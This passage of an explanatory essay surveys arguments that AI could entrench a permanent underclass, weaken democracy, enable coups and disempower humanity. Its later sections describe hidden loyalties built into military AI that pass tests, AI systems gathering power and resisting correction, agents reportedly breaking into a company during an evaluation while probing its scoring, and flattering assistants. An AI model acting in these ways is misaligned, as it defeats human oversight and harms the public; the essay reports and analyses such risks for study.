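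Trammell and Patel add that founders currently interrupt wealthy dynasties, because part of every big new fortune goes to people who were not already rich. If AI systems start the companies instead, that part will go to whoever owns the systems.

In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay with Nils Gilman in the magazine Noema, the economist Branko Milanović (2026) describes how closely high pay and ownership have become linked. The political theorist James Burnham predicted in 1941 that managers would displace capitalists, but managers became capitalists themselves. About 3 per cent of Americans are now in the top tenth on all three of earnings from work, income from capital and total income. This group has grown since the early 1980s, almost exactly in step with rising income inequality and falling mobility between generations. In Mexico the equivalent group is less than 1 per cent of the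 population, because the rich there don't work for a wage and well-paid professionals own too little capital.

That correlation does not show that the group caused mobility to fall, but it does suggest how automation could make it harder to become rich in the United States. Someone with both a high salary and a large portfolio could lose the salary and stay rich, while a young doctor who lost her salary could no longer use it to build a portfolio.

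AI has so far made it easier to advance within some jobs. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by about 30 per cent among the less skilled and less experienced. In an experiment with nearly 1,200 adults, access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task. These results are evidence against the idea that AI must widen gaps between workers, but we can infer little from them about a future in which firms no longer need novices or experts.

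With wages gone, a child's wealth would depend on how much her parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. Knowledge, habits and genes would matter less, because they now help children mainly by raising their earnings. Trammell and Patel expect families to protect their capital with trusts that stop heirs from spending it, because an heir who squandered it could never earn it back. Long lives would delay inheritance, so people might be poor for decades and enormously rich late in life.

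Large families have historically broken up fortunes. Alexander notes that if a tycoon and each of his children have four children, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. High returns would weaken this effect, since a fortune that grows by 18 per cent a year makes up for a four-way split in less than nine years. Alexander replies that future technology might let rich people have thousands of children, which would divide even a fast-growing fortune. He still doubts this would matter much, because only some plutocrats would split their fortunes.

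### Countries that could no longer catch up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' supply of workers who are not yet productively employed. A rich country has to invent something new to grow, while a poor one can import existing machines and methods and put its people to work with them. If machines can run without workers, that advantage disappears. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person.

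Automated factories could still move to poor countries, since they would no longer depend on local skills. A factory in Malawi would raise the country's output, but the profits would go to its owners abroad unless the government taxed them. Natural resources would help some countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. Yet resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

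Some damage could come well before full automation. Social Europe warns that cheap machine expertise threatens India and the Philippines, which have grown by exporting services. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes how people could lose access to the economy even if AI cannot do their work. If AI systems decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, they will favour people with digital records of their identity and transactions. A street trader without such records gets no loan, so she builds up no credit history, which makes the next refusal more likely.

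In Lechuga López and Lara's worst case, rich countries need neither the labour nor the markets of poor ones and are interested only in their land and minerals. They contrast this with colonial rule, which exploited people but needed their labour. They think a milder outcome is more likely, in which today's inequality deepens. In their best case, AI gives a remote village the same medical and educational advice as a capital city. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often AI systems exclude people. They also predict that rich people in poor countries will stay connected to the AI economy, so a national average could hide much of the exclusion.

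National redistribution would not solve this. The street trader would not receive a dividend that American voters award themselves, and her own government may have little AI income to tax. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become even more valuable than it is now, but they call the hope for it utopian.

### Could returns stay high enough?

Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel skip the possibility that the capital share rises a long way and then stops, as it would if returns became too low to cover depreciation and still reward saving. He suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers also require 3 per cent for waiting, capital must earn at least 33 per cent every year to keep outgrowing labour. With the same depreciation, the two families' machines would have to bring in 50 per cent of their value every year to leave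 a net return of 20 per cent.

If returns fell too low for capital to keep growing, workers would keep some part of national income, and a family without capital could still save from its pay. This weakens the argument that the inequality would be permanent, but the lower returns would not spread ownership. Suppose capital stopped growing at a net return of 4 per cent. Families willing to save for 3 per cent would keep buying capital, families who wanted 5 per cent would sell, and ownership could become more concentrated even though the total amount of capital stayed the same. Albrecht's model can't show whether this would happen, because he uses the split of income between labour and capital as a proxy for inequality, which he admits is a big assumption.

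### Would voters put up with it?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, and calls it "basic math". But he finds some of their unstated premises hard to believe: that people will remain the main owners of capital even though AI systems could invest it better, that people will keep making sensible decisions in a world of minds far superior to their own, and that the law will protect their property however much they own. If AI systems ended up owning everything instead, people without capital would still have nothing, and the rich would have nothing either.

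Zvi's political objection is more hopeful. If voters still controlled the government, he would expect them to redistribute wealth on a massive scale long before one family owned most of the world. If they had lost control, whoever had taken it would decide how to divide the wealth. In either case, politics would determine the outcome more than saving rates would.

Alexander also thinks governments are quite likely to intervene. Voters who tolerate large fortunes because capitalism makes the economy grow might be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats who do no work. A government could use taxes to reduce a fortune's share of the economy gradually. If taxes held the fortune's growth to 12 per cent a year while the economy grew by 15 per cent, that share would halve about every 26 years. But Alexander notes that American campaigners for a wealth tax have been fighting hard and losing. Laine also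 doubts that states would stay as generous once they no longer needed a skilled and prosperous workforce.

Even a modest transfer could let people acquire capital. In one of Alexander's examples, everyone receives $50,000 a year, and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of superhuman AI. Someone who invests half her payment has $25 million a year later, while friends who spent all of theirs have only their next $50,000. Nobody should count on a thousandfold return, but saving would also build capital at much lower returns. Someone who saves $25,000 a year at 20 per cent has about $4.7 million after 20 years. She would then have substantial capital, though she would never catch up with today's billionaires, whose wealth would grow at least as fast as hers.

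This only works if the payment exceeds her living costs and she is allowed to invest the rest. Alexander adds that people who start investing early would pull far ahead of those born later, so the widest gaps might eventually be between generations.

### Can a rich person belong to an underclass?

In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander makes fun of the worry. He sees only "a tiny shoreline" of futures, between human extinction and limitless plenty, in which oligarchs capture everything. Even then, he tells readers, the worst that could happen to them is owning a moon, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. Alexander doesn't estimate how likely those futures are, and his joke depends on the goodwill of the rich, whose gifts might provide plenty without giving anyone a right to it.

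Zvi would happily accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and ageing had ended. He says Patel would object to the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects to a scenario in which some people buy up other people's claims to galaxies. The scenario's epilogue treats the resulting underclass, "rich by 2026 standards", as a tolerable downside of a wonderful future. The post argues that the inequality arises only because the rules let people sell their claims, and that those rules are a choice.

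Neither absolute wealth nor a wide gap in wealth determines whether a permanent underclass exists. Members of an underclass need not be destitute. The second family in the example owns $11.7 million of growing capital, so it does not belong to an underclass, even though the first family owns 33 times as much. The disagreement is about which harms would remain once everybody was comfortable.

Material need would be the easiest problem to remove. Zvi notes that in an economy that rich, a very small tax could support everyone, if someone could enforce it. The rich might outbid others for some scarce things, but Trammell and Patel expect them to want the world's most beautiful beaches rather than ordinary houses around Kansas City.

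The effect of inequality on status is harder to judge. Zvi cites an analysis of many studies that concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health, but no study could have included a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Alexander imagines rich and poor living on different planets and hardly ever meeting, which might keep people from comparing themselves. If only status were at stake, the fear of a permanent underclass would mostly be a complaint by well-paid engineers that they will be less rich than they expected.

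Zvi accepts only the part of the objection that concerns power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to claim that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political influence and says he no longer can. Someone with a generous allowance still depends on whoever sets it. A 33-fold gap in wealth hardly matters if both families only want to eat well, but the richer family can outbid the other every time if they both want to buy the same newspaper company.

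## How lost wages could become lost political influence

People who can't match a billionaire's spending have other ways to influence a government. They pay its taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army, strike and vote, and rulers who ignore them risk losing revenue, order or office. In their essay collection *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove most of this leverage at once. Laine is the blogger whose best-case outcome for automation was a richer and more unequal Norway, and the essays explain why he and Drago expect most countries to do worse.

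### Why governments and firms invest in people

Drago and Laine think large organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' leaders, by voting them out or revolting. Most modern governments rely on taxes from a varied economy, so they collect more when their citizens become more productive. This gives even a cynical government a reason to build schools, keep courts honest and let people start businesses. Firms have a similar reason to treat their staff well. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have offered free meals and laundry to keep employees from leaving for rivals.

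Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's education, and she goes on to pay $400,000 more in tax than she would have paid without it. The government gains $250,000, whether or not any minister cares about her. If AI can do her job for less than she needs to live on, the extra tax disappears and her education becomes a pure cost. Drago and Laine accept that her parents may still want a human teacher for her, but their preference gives the government no financial reason to pay for one.

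Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and govern badly. They expect that governments will get their revenue from AI companies and spend less on making people productive. People without earnings would have little to bargain with, and the firms that used to sell to them would gradually disappear. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind rivals that did not. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it, guard it and administer the revenue.

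But governments have reasons besides money to look after people. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but will never repay an investment in their skills. Losing revenue from workers would therefore lead governments to neglect people only if people also lost the power to punish their rulers.

### Taxes that need no consent, soldiers who never refuse

A government funded by AI profits might have less need of its citizens' consent. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces this idea to studies of early modern England and France, where people demanded representation when the monarch tried to raise taxes. A ruler with his own income doesn't have to ask them for money. If a tenth of all workers go on strike, a government that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from workers loses 9 per cent of its revenue during the strike, compared with 1 per cent for a government that gets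 10 per cent from them.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil or mining does in these countries, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But the share alone is a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Norway and Congo have almost the same share, yet Norway is a prosperous democracy, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

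AI profits would also reach the government less directly than oil money does. Political scientists call a government that depends on oil money a rentier state. In the standard definition, which Ross reports, foreigners pay the money straight to the state, and only a few people help to produce it. AI profits would go to companies first, so a government that taxed them would need the companies' cooperation.

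AI companies could therefore gain the leverage that workers lose. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that these companies could in effect hold a national strike against a country by cutting off software it depends on. He also says that governments desperate for growth might exempt them from ordinary regulation and later absorb them into the security services. The companies and the state would then be partners, with less reason to restrain each other. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe that deserves attention.

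Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Trammell and Patel note that a robotic army would obey its commanders even if they had no popular support, which could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and their subjects before. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. Carvalho adds the example of the samurai, whose skill with the sword was useless against conscripted peasants with rifles. Robotic soldiers could concentrate power, as bronze did, if only a few people could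 afford or control them. Cheap drones might help rebels instead, although Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat in time.

A government might gain only one of these advantages. If it had robotic police but still depended on workers' taxes, it could crush a protest but would lose tax revenue if it ruined the protesters. If it lived on AI profits but had a human army, it would have to keep its soldiers, and probably their families, content. People would have the least protection from a government that had both advantages.

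### Does oil harm democracy?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil money harms democracy. Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East, even after he allowed for other influences such as Islam. He found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

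Exports of other minerals had a similar association with authoritarian rule, but exports of other commodities did not. This fits the idea that rulers respect people whose labour they need, since farming employs far more people than mining for the same value of exports. However, money from crops goes mostly to private farmers and traders, while governments capture much of the money from mines. Ross's finding cannot show which of these differences matters.

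A comparison between countries also cannot easily show that oil caused the dictatorships. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in the 1930s. Haber and Menaldo raised this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting national traits. They also accounted for changes that affected the whole world in a given year. They found no evidence of a resource curse.

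Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and argued that it combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then captured far more of it, and Andersen and Ross argued that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after that change. If they are right, the political effect of AI profits would also depend on who received them.

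Researchers continued to disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several statistical methods and three measures of democracy and freedom, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's work on Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still judged that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

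Oil revenue could keep dictators in power without turning democracies into dictatorships. On this evidence, AI revenue is a more plausible threat to people already living under authoritarian rule than to citizens of established democracies.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the best-known case of a democracy that found oil and remained one. Its fuel exports were substantial, at about 13 per cent of the economy in the mid-1990s by Ross's figures, slightly above his 12 per cent for Iran in 1983. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, sound courts, a critical press and little corruption. For this reason, the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway.

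Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found the same pattern across a larger group of countries. Most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Having good institutions when oil is discovered seems to matter more than the oil itself.

Dictators with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat for decades, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, because a small circle around the president kept the money.

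Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat spent oil money on welfare to pacify their people. Drago and Laine don't find this very reassuring, because a ruler who buys off his people can return to repression later. AI surveillance and autonomous drones could also make the threat of revolt no longer credible, which would leave Oman's children dependent on the ruler's goodwill.

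Norway shows that a good democracy can survive a large income from oil. But although oil employs few Norwegians, the rest of the economy still needs nurses, builders and engineers, who can strike and who pay taxes. We therefore can't infer from Norway whether a good democracy could survive if nobody's work were worth paying for.

### Did democracy depend on workers?

No country has yet been in that position, so the argument relies on theories of why democracy spread. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. Workers had reason to expect that a frightened elite would withdraw any better benefits it offered once the unrest had passed. Giving them the vote was a more believable concession, because it gave them lasting influence over policy. Carvalho similarly explains the welfare state as industrial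 countries' response to the threat of socialist revolution.

In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel argued that if workers gained political power because the economy needed them, they may lose it when AI makes their labor unnecessary. Elites would no longer have to make concessions, and might reverse old ones if nobody could punish them for it.

History supports the theory only in part. The Soviet Union had an enormous industrial workforce and no free elections. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most of its people worked on farms. Workers' economic power was not enough to produce democracy, and not always necessary for it. India suggests that a country can adopt democracy partly because its leaders believe in it. The theory is more persuasive about how people win the vote than about how they lose it. Taking the vote away from people who have long had it requires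 someone to organise the attempt, and officials and soldiers to go along with it.

Trammell and Patel accept that labour will lose its economic power, but deny that workers must lose political power as a result. People can have power because they are needed for production or because they could do great damage, and Trammell and Patel think the capacity for damage may remain widespread under full automation. Their example, which they do not recommend, is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They think a society could, with some imagination, give ordinary people enough disruptive power to demand a say but too little to devastate the world. They compare the problem to fitness, which people once got from physical work and now have to get at the gym.

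This is a fair point about where power comes from, but disruption is a poor substitute for a strike. A strike needs many people to agree, harms the employer gradually and ends when the two sides settle. The threat of a virus would give one fanatic as much leverage as a large group of reasonable people, and the government would have strong reason to find him. If Drago and Laine are right about surveillance, it would usually succeed. Trammell and Patel don't say what a safer form of disruptive power would look like.

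Trammell and Patel also disagree with Drago and Laine about the remedy. Drago and Laine want engineers to build AI that makes people more productive and to give everyone control over their own AI, so that governments and firms keep needing people. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless. They put more trust in democracy, and argue that redistribution would become easier while democracy lasted, partly because high rewards would no longer be needed to make people work hard.

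### Law as more than a servant of capital

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complains that people who predict a permanent underclass treat law and institutions as if they only served capital. Owning a company is a legal claim. A shareholder in Ohio who owns part of a robot factory in Texas can collect her profits only because registries record her shares, courts uphold them and police protect the building. A government that can do this can also tax her, so anyone who predicts a permanent underclass has to explain why the institutions that enforce property rights would be unable to limit them.

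Krier does worry about governments. With Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond, he has described how AI could produce a "Despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming power over its people. Drago and Laine use this idea in their own argument, but Krier objects to the assumption that owners will automatically control that state.

Drago and Laine agree that culture and institutions change slowly, but expect material incentives to outweigh this in the long run. They rely on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became rigid hierarchies and that industry later rewarded countries for educating and freeing their people. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality on record to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. By this account, voters have almost never brought about such a reduction by choice.

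Both sides have some evidence. Morris describes changes in whole types of society over centuries, so a particular country could do better or worse than this pattern for generations. Norway did better, and so did the countries in Masi and Ricciuti's study that were already democratic. But *The Great Leveler* gives good reason to doubt that voters would redistribute fortunes on the scale that full automation might require, even if the law allowed it. Krier's objection is strong against the claim that lost wages must lead to lost political influence, but weaker against the claim that they make it more likely.

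People outside the countries that own the AI have the least institutional protection. They cannot vote in American or Chinese elections, and in the worst case that Lechuga López and Lara describe, they would also lose the leverage their labour and markets give them now.

### Seizing a state with obedient AI

Institutions that withstand a slow change in incentives could still fall to a sudden attack. A coup has usually required many accomplices. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to follow them and officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how obedient AI could replace these accomplices.

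A leader or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, so that they pass every test but help the plotters during a coup. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else could respond.

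Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier on balance. Control over an army of machines would be more centralised, so fewer people would have to agree to an attack. But that control could also be stricter, because programmers can write permissions into the software, whereas human armies rely on custom and conscience. For example, a country might require ten officials from different parties to approve any deployment in its capital. This safeguard would work only as long as the plotters could not rewrite the software.

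An AI-enabled coup differs from a takeover by AI systems in that a few people seize power, and the systems do exactly what those people want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same distinction in expert opinion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One camp assumes that the operators of a superintelligence will keep control of it, and fears or hopes that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. Another expects even the operators to lose control.

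Aligning AI with the few people who control it would make matters worse for everyone else, because people plotting to seize power need systems that always obey. Carvalho asks who will control those few people, and suspects that their tyranny might not be much better than a catastrophe caused by AI.

A small group could take power in a coup while most people still had jobs, and then decide who may own the machines that replace workers. In that case, most people would lose their political influence before their wages, and the permanent underclass would be a result of the coup.

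One safeguard is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to do. To do so, the AI must judge for itself which orders are illegal. That independence would let it refuse a plotter's orders, but could also lead it to resist a lawful government trying to correct it or switch it off.

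## Loss of control: sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

An AI system that resisted correction would be dangerous even if nobody were plotting a coup, because it might take power from everyone, including would-be dictators.

### The takeover argument

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that looks good, so the system may learn a different goal that merely tends to produce such behaviour. For example, a system trained to satisfy customers might learn to raise the recorded satisfaction score instead. Goals like this are usually easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. A system that understood its situation would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even though nobody had given it a desire for power. If it were also much better than people at planning, persuasion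 and hacking, it might succeed at both.

Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* relies on four premises. The first is that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. The second is that, if they can, competition and poor coordination will lead them to do it. The third is that some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment is a hard technical problem and many groups may build powerful AI. The fourth is that misaligned systems will try to take power, because power is useful for a wide range of goals. The fourth premise seems the easiest to doubt. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task has little to gain from conquering the world, so the premise holds only for misaligned systems with ambitious, long-lasting goals. But companies have commercial reasons to build AI that pursues long projects.

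In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In an August investigation, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. Such incidents show that AI agents can exceed their authorisation and cooperate to do so, but not that they have lasting goals of their own or could hold power against people determined to stop them.

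### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of a longer paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever plotted to take it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing a career, summarises their case as six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well.
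2. They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labour and thinking.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, these systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which could make the systems serve people even worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
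6. People could gradually and perhaps permanently lose their influence. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

Votes and purchases are forms of explicit control, which people use deliberately to change what an institution does. Implicit control comes from an institution's need for people, and it doesn't have to be deliberate. If a hospital's managers impose a dangerous rota, nurses will complain, fall ill or resign. The managers therefore have to take nurses' needs into account, even though the nurses aren't trying to govern the health service. If the hospital were automated, voters and patients could still influence it, but there would be no nurses whose needs the managers had to consider.

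Human staff can also limit the harm from a bad instruction. An editor told to attract as many readers as possible may still drop a popular story because it would ruin an innocent man, whereas an AI editor that obeyed the instruction perfectly would publish it.

However, being needed does not always protect people. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly, because the workers could not leave or vote. An institution's need for labour seems to protect people mainly when they can withhold it. The first claim is also only roughly true. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that societies wage wars and pollute, but points out that people have on the whole become richer and longer-lived. The argument can still hold, because losing implicit control would matter even if it is only part of what keeps societies serving people's interests.

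### How people could lose the economy

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people with AI even when many of those involved would prefer otherwise, mainly because of competition. If one insurer lets AI settle claims in seconds while its rival has a person approve each payment, the rival will be slower and more expensive and lose customers. AI is also easier to expand than a human workforce. A doctor takes a decade or more to train, but a company with one good AI system can copy it onto as many chips as it can rent.

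Weak regulation of AI also favours it over human workers. Employers have to pay social security contributions for their staff and obey rules on wages and safety, while few comparable rules apply to AI. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire. If students avoid translation and agencies stop training beginners, there will be few good human translators in ten years, even if the machines disappoint. A firm that regretted automating would then struggle to find people to hire. The fall in hiring of young people that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured could cause this kind of shortage if it lasted.

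The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. People with a shrinking share of the economy might stay rich for a while, but become unable to meet their basic needs if they had to compete with machines for scarce resources. Suppose human spending doubles while the whole economy, now mostly machines trading with machines, grows a hundredfold. People's share of spending falls from 100 to 2 per cent, though they can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if the price of farmland has risen a hundredfold with the economy, they can afford only a fiftieth of the land they use today.

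*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme version of this. In one scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons and become most of the world's producers, consumers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are a small minority, and most of them starve although nobody set out to exterminate them. The scenario depends on governments giving robots property rights and votes, which human voters could refuse. Without those rights, people would still legally own the machines' income, though that ownership could also erode.

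### Culture, the state and the links between them

Ideas that ruin their followers have tended not to last. A sect that forbids farming soon runs out of members, and a country that adopts a disastrous ideology falls behind its neighbours. If AI systems produced most books, films and political arguments, and did the work that keeps a society going, an idea could keep spreading while harming everyone who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, accepts that this would remove an important constraint on culture.

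The critic doubted that culture would turn against people as long as they were the ones paying for it. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture largely determines what people want to buy. He said that people with almost no money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, often influence right-wing debate in the United States. The critic countered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. But a co-author replied that human owners already publish clickbait because it makes money. Human ownership alone would therefore not give anyone a reason to make culture good for its audience.

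Governments that no longer needed taxpayers could also come to depend less on human judgement. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, then rely on other AI systems to apply them. Parliament would keep its formal authority, but its members would understand less and less of what they approved.

Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. Suppose AI-run firms come to pay most of a country's taxes. Ministers listen to them more closely, and the firms fund campaigns that portray human oversight as old-fashioned. Voters then accept weaker oversight rules, and the firms replace more of their staff. People who expect to lose their jobs often count on the state to look after them and on voters to keep the state honest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these protections at once.

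The critic asks why these links should make things worse, given that the economy, culture and state all start out serving people fairly well. Prosperous citizens could pay for good journalism, and well-informed voters could regulate firms. A co-author replied that the links could just as easily make things worse. That is true, but then the links are a reason to expect large changes, not necessarily bad ones. The case for expecting harm depends mostly on how strong competition is.

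### Does the argument assume that alignment has failed?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in charge. If AI systems served their owners faithfully, the presidents and chief executives who controlled them should keep their power, even if everyone else fared badly. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

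Kulveit answered that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means an AI system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen. If it means AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment could not happen.

He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If it served the state as an institution, the president might end up approving decisions that no human had really made. Kulveit thinks leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. The critic asked why these leaders wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals, or why an AI devoted to the state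 wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

The paper's argument is most distinctive when AI is aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to protect people's long-term interests. The critic doubts that this middle level of alignment would last, because people could set millions of AIs to work on improving it. Reasonably trustworthy AIs would succeed, the critic argues, while if the AIs secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

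But the problem might also grow as fast as the effort to solve it. Working out what people would want becomes harder as AI takes on more complex activities, and firms might devote less and less of their computing to the question. Nobody knows how difficult alignment will be, so the middle level could last for months or decades. A co-author added that it is a weak objection to say the argument depends on misalignment, since he does not consider today's systems aligned.

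### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

A leader about to lose power would presumably want to know, but she might not have a truthful AI adviser to tell her. In a scenario from the same critique, people prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side, so companies stop selling assistants that give unwelcome forecasts. Company staff might even come to believe their own products' reassurances. The critic doubts that this would go so far, because customers would still demand accuracy wherever they could check it, and assistants that are accurate on those subjects might also be accurate on others.

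*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own or act against their values. Taking advice did not in itself count as disempowerment. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with a higher risk of disempowerment, so training an assistant to win users' approval might increase that risk.

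The study covers individual conversations, so it cannot show whether institutions are losing control. It does suggest how disempowerment could begin before AI can work alone. People working without AI may first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams' work reflected human values less well but cost less, it could displace work done by people alone, even though every team still had a human member.

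An adviser can also gain power by being right. Suppose a finance minister checks every recommendation at first, then checks 10 per cent fewer each month as her confidence grows. After two years she checks only about 8 per cent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A safety test before release might correctly show that no single answer could do much harm, without indicating how much influence the system would have two years later. The minister's growing trust would be reasonable if the advice were good. The danger is that she would also stop checking advice whose quality takes decades to become clear.

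### Would owners and voters correct the drift?

80,000 Hours describes how a company's directors could keep their legal authority but find it increasingly costly to use. They adopt an AI system because it earns more than their managers did. Later they overrule it, and the share price collapses because the system had the better strategy. After that, they rarely overrule it. Government officials could also lose control if they no longer understood the systems running public services well enough to change them.

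Kulveit compares such people to the British monarch. The tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. Another participant in the same discussion objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side fought and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. This history shows that powerful people can keep their formal role after losing real power, but it is weak evidence that they fail to notice the loss.

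Even leaders who noticed they were handing control to AI might not be able to stop. How hard it would be depends on whether keeping people in charge reduces a company's resources once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one gives up a tenth of its resources to make its AI controllable. If both then grow at the same rate, the careful company stays at 90 per cent of its rival's size. If human oversight instead cuts its growth from 20 to 18 per cent a year, it will be only 43 per cent as large as its rival after 50 years, and the gap will keep widening. Its owners would be under constant pressure to give up the oversight unless a law or an agreement bound both companies.

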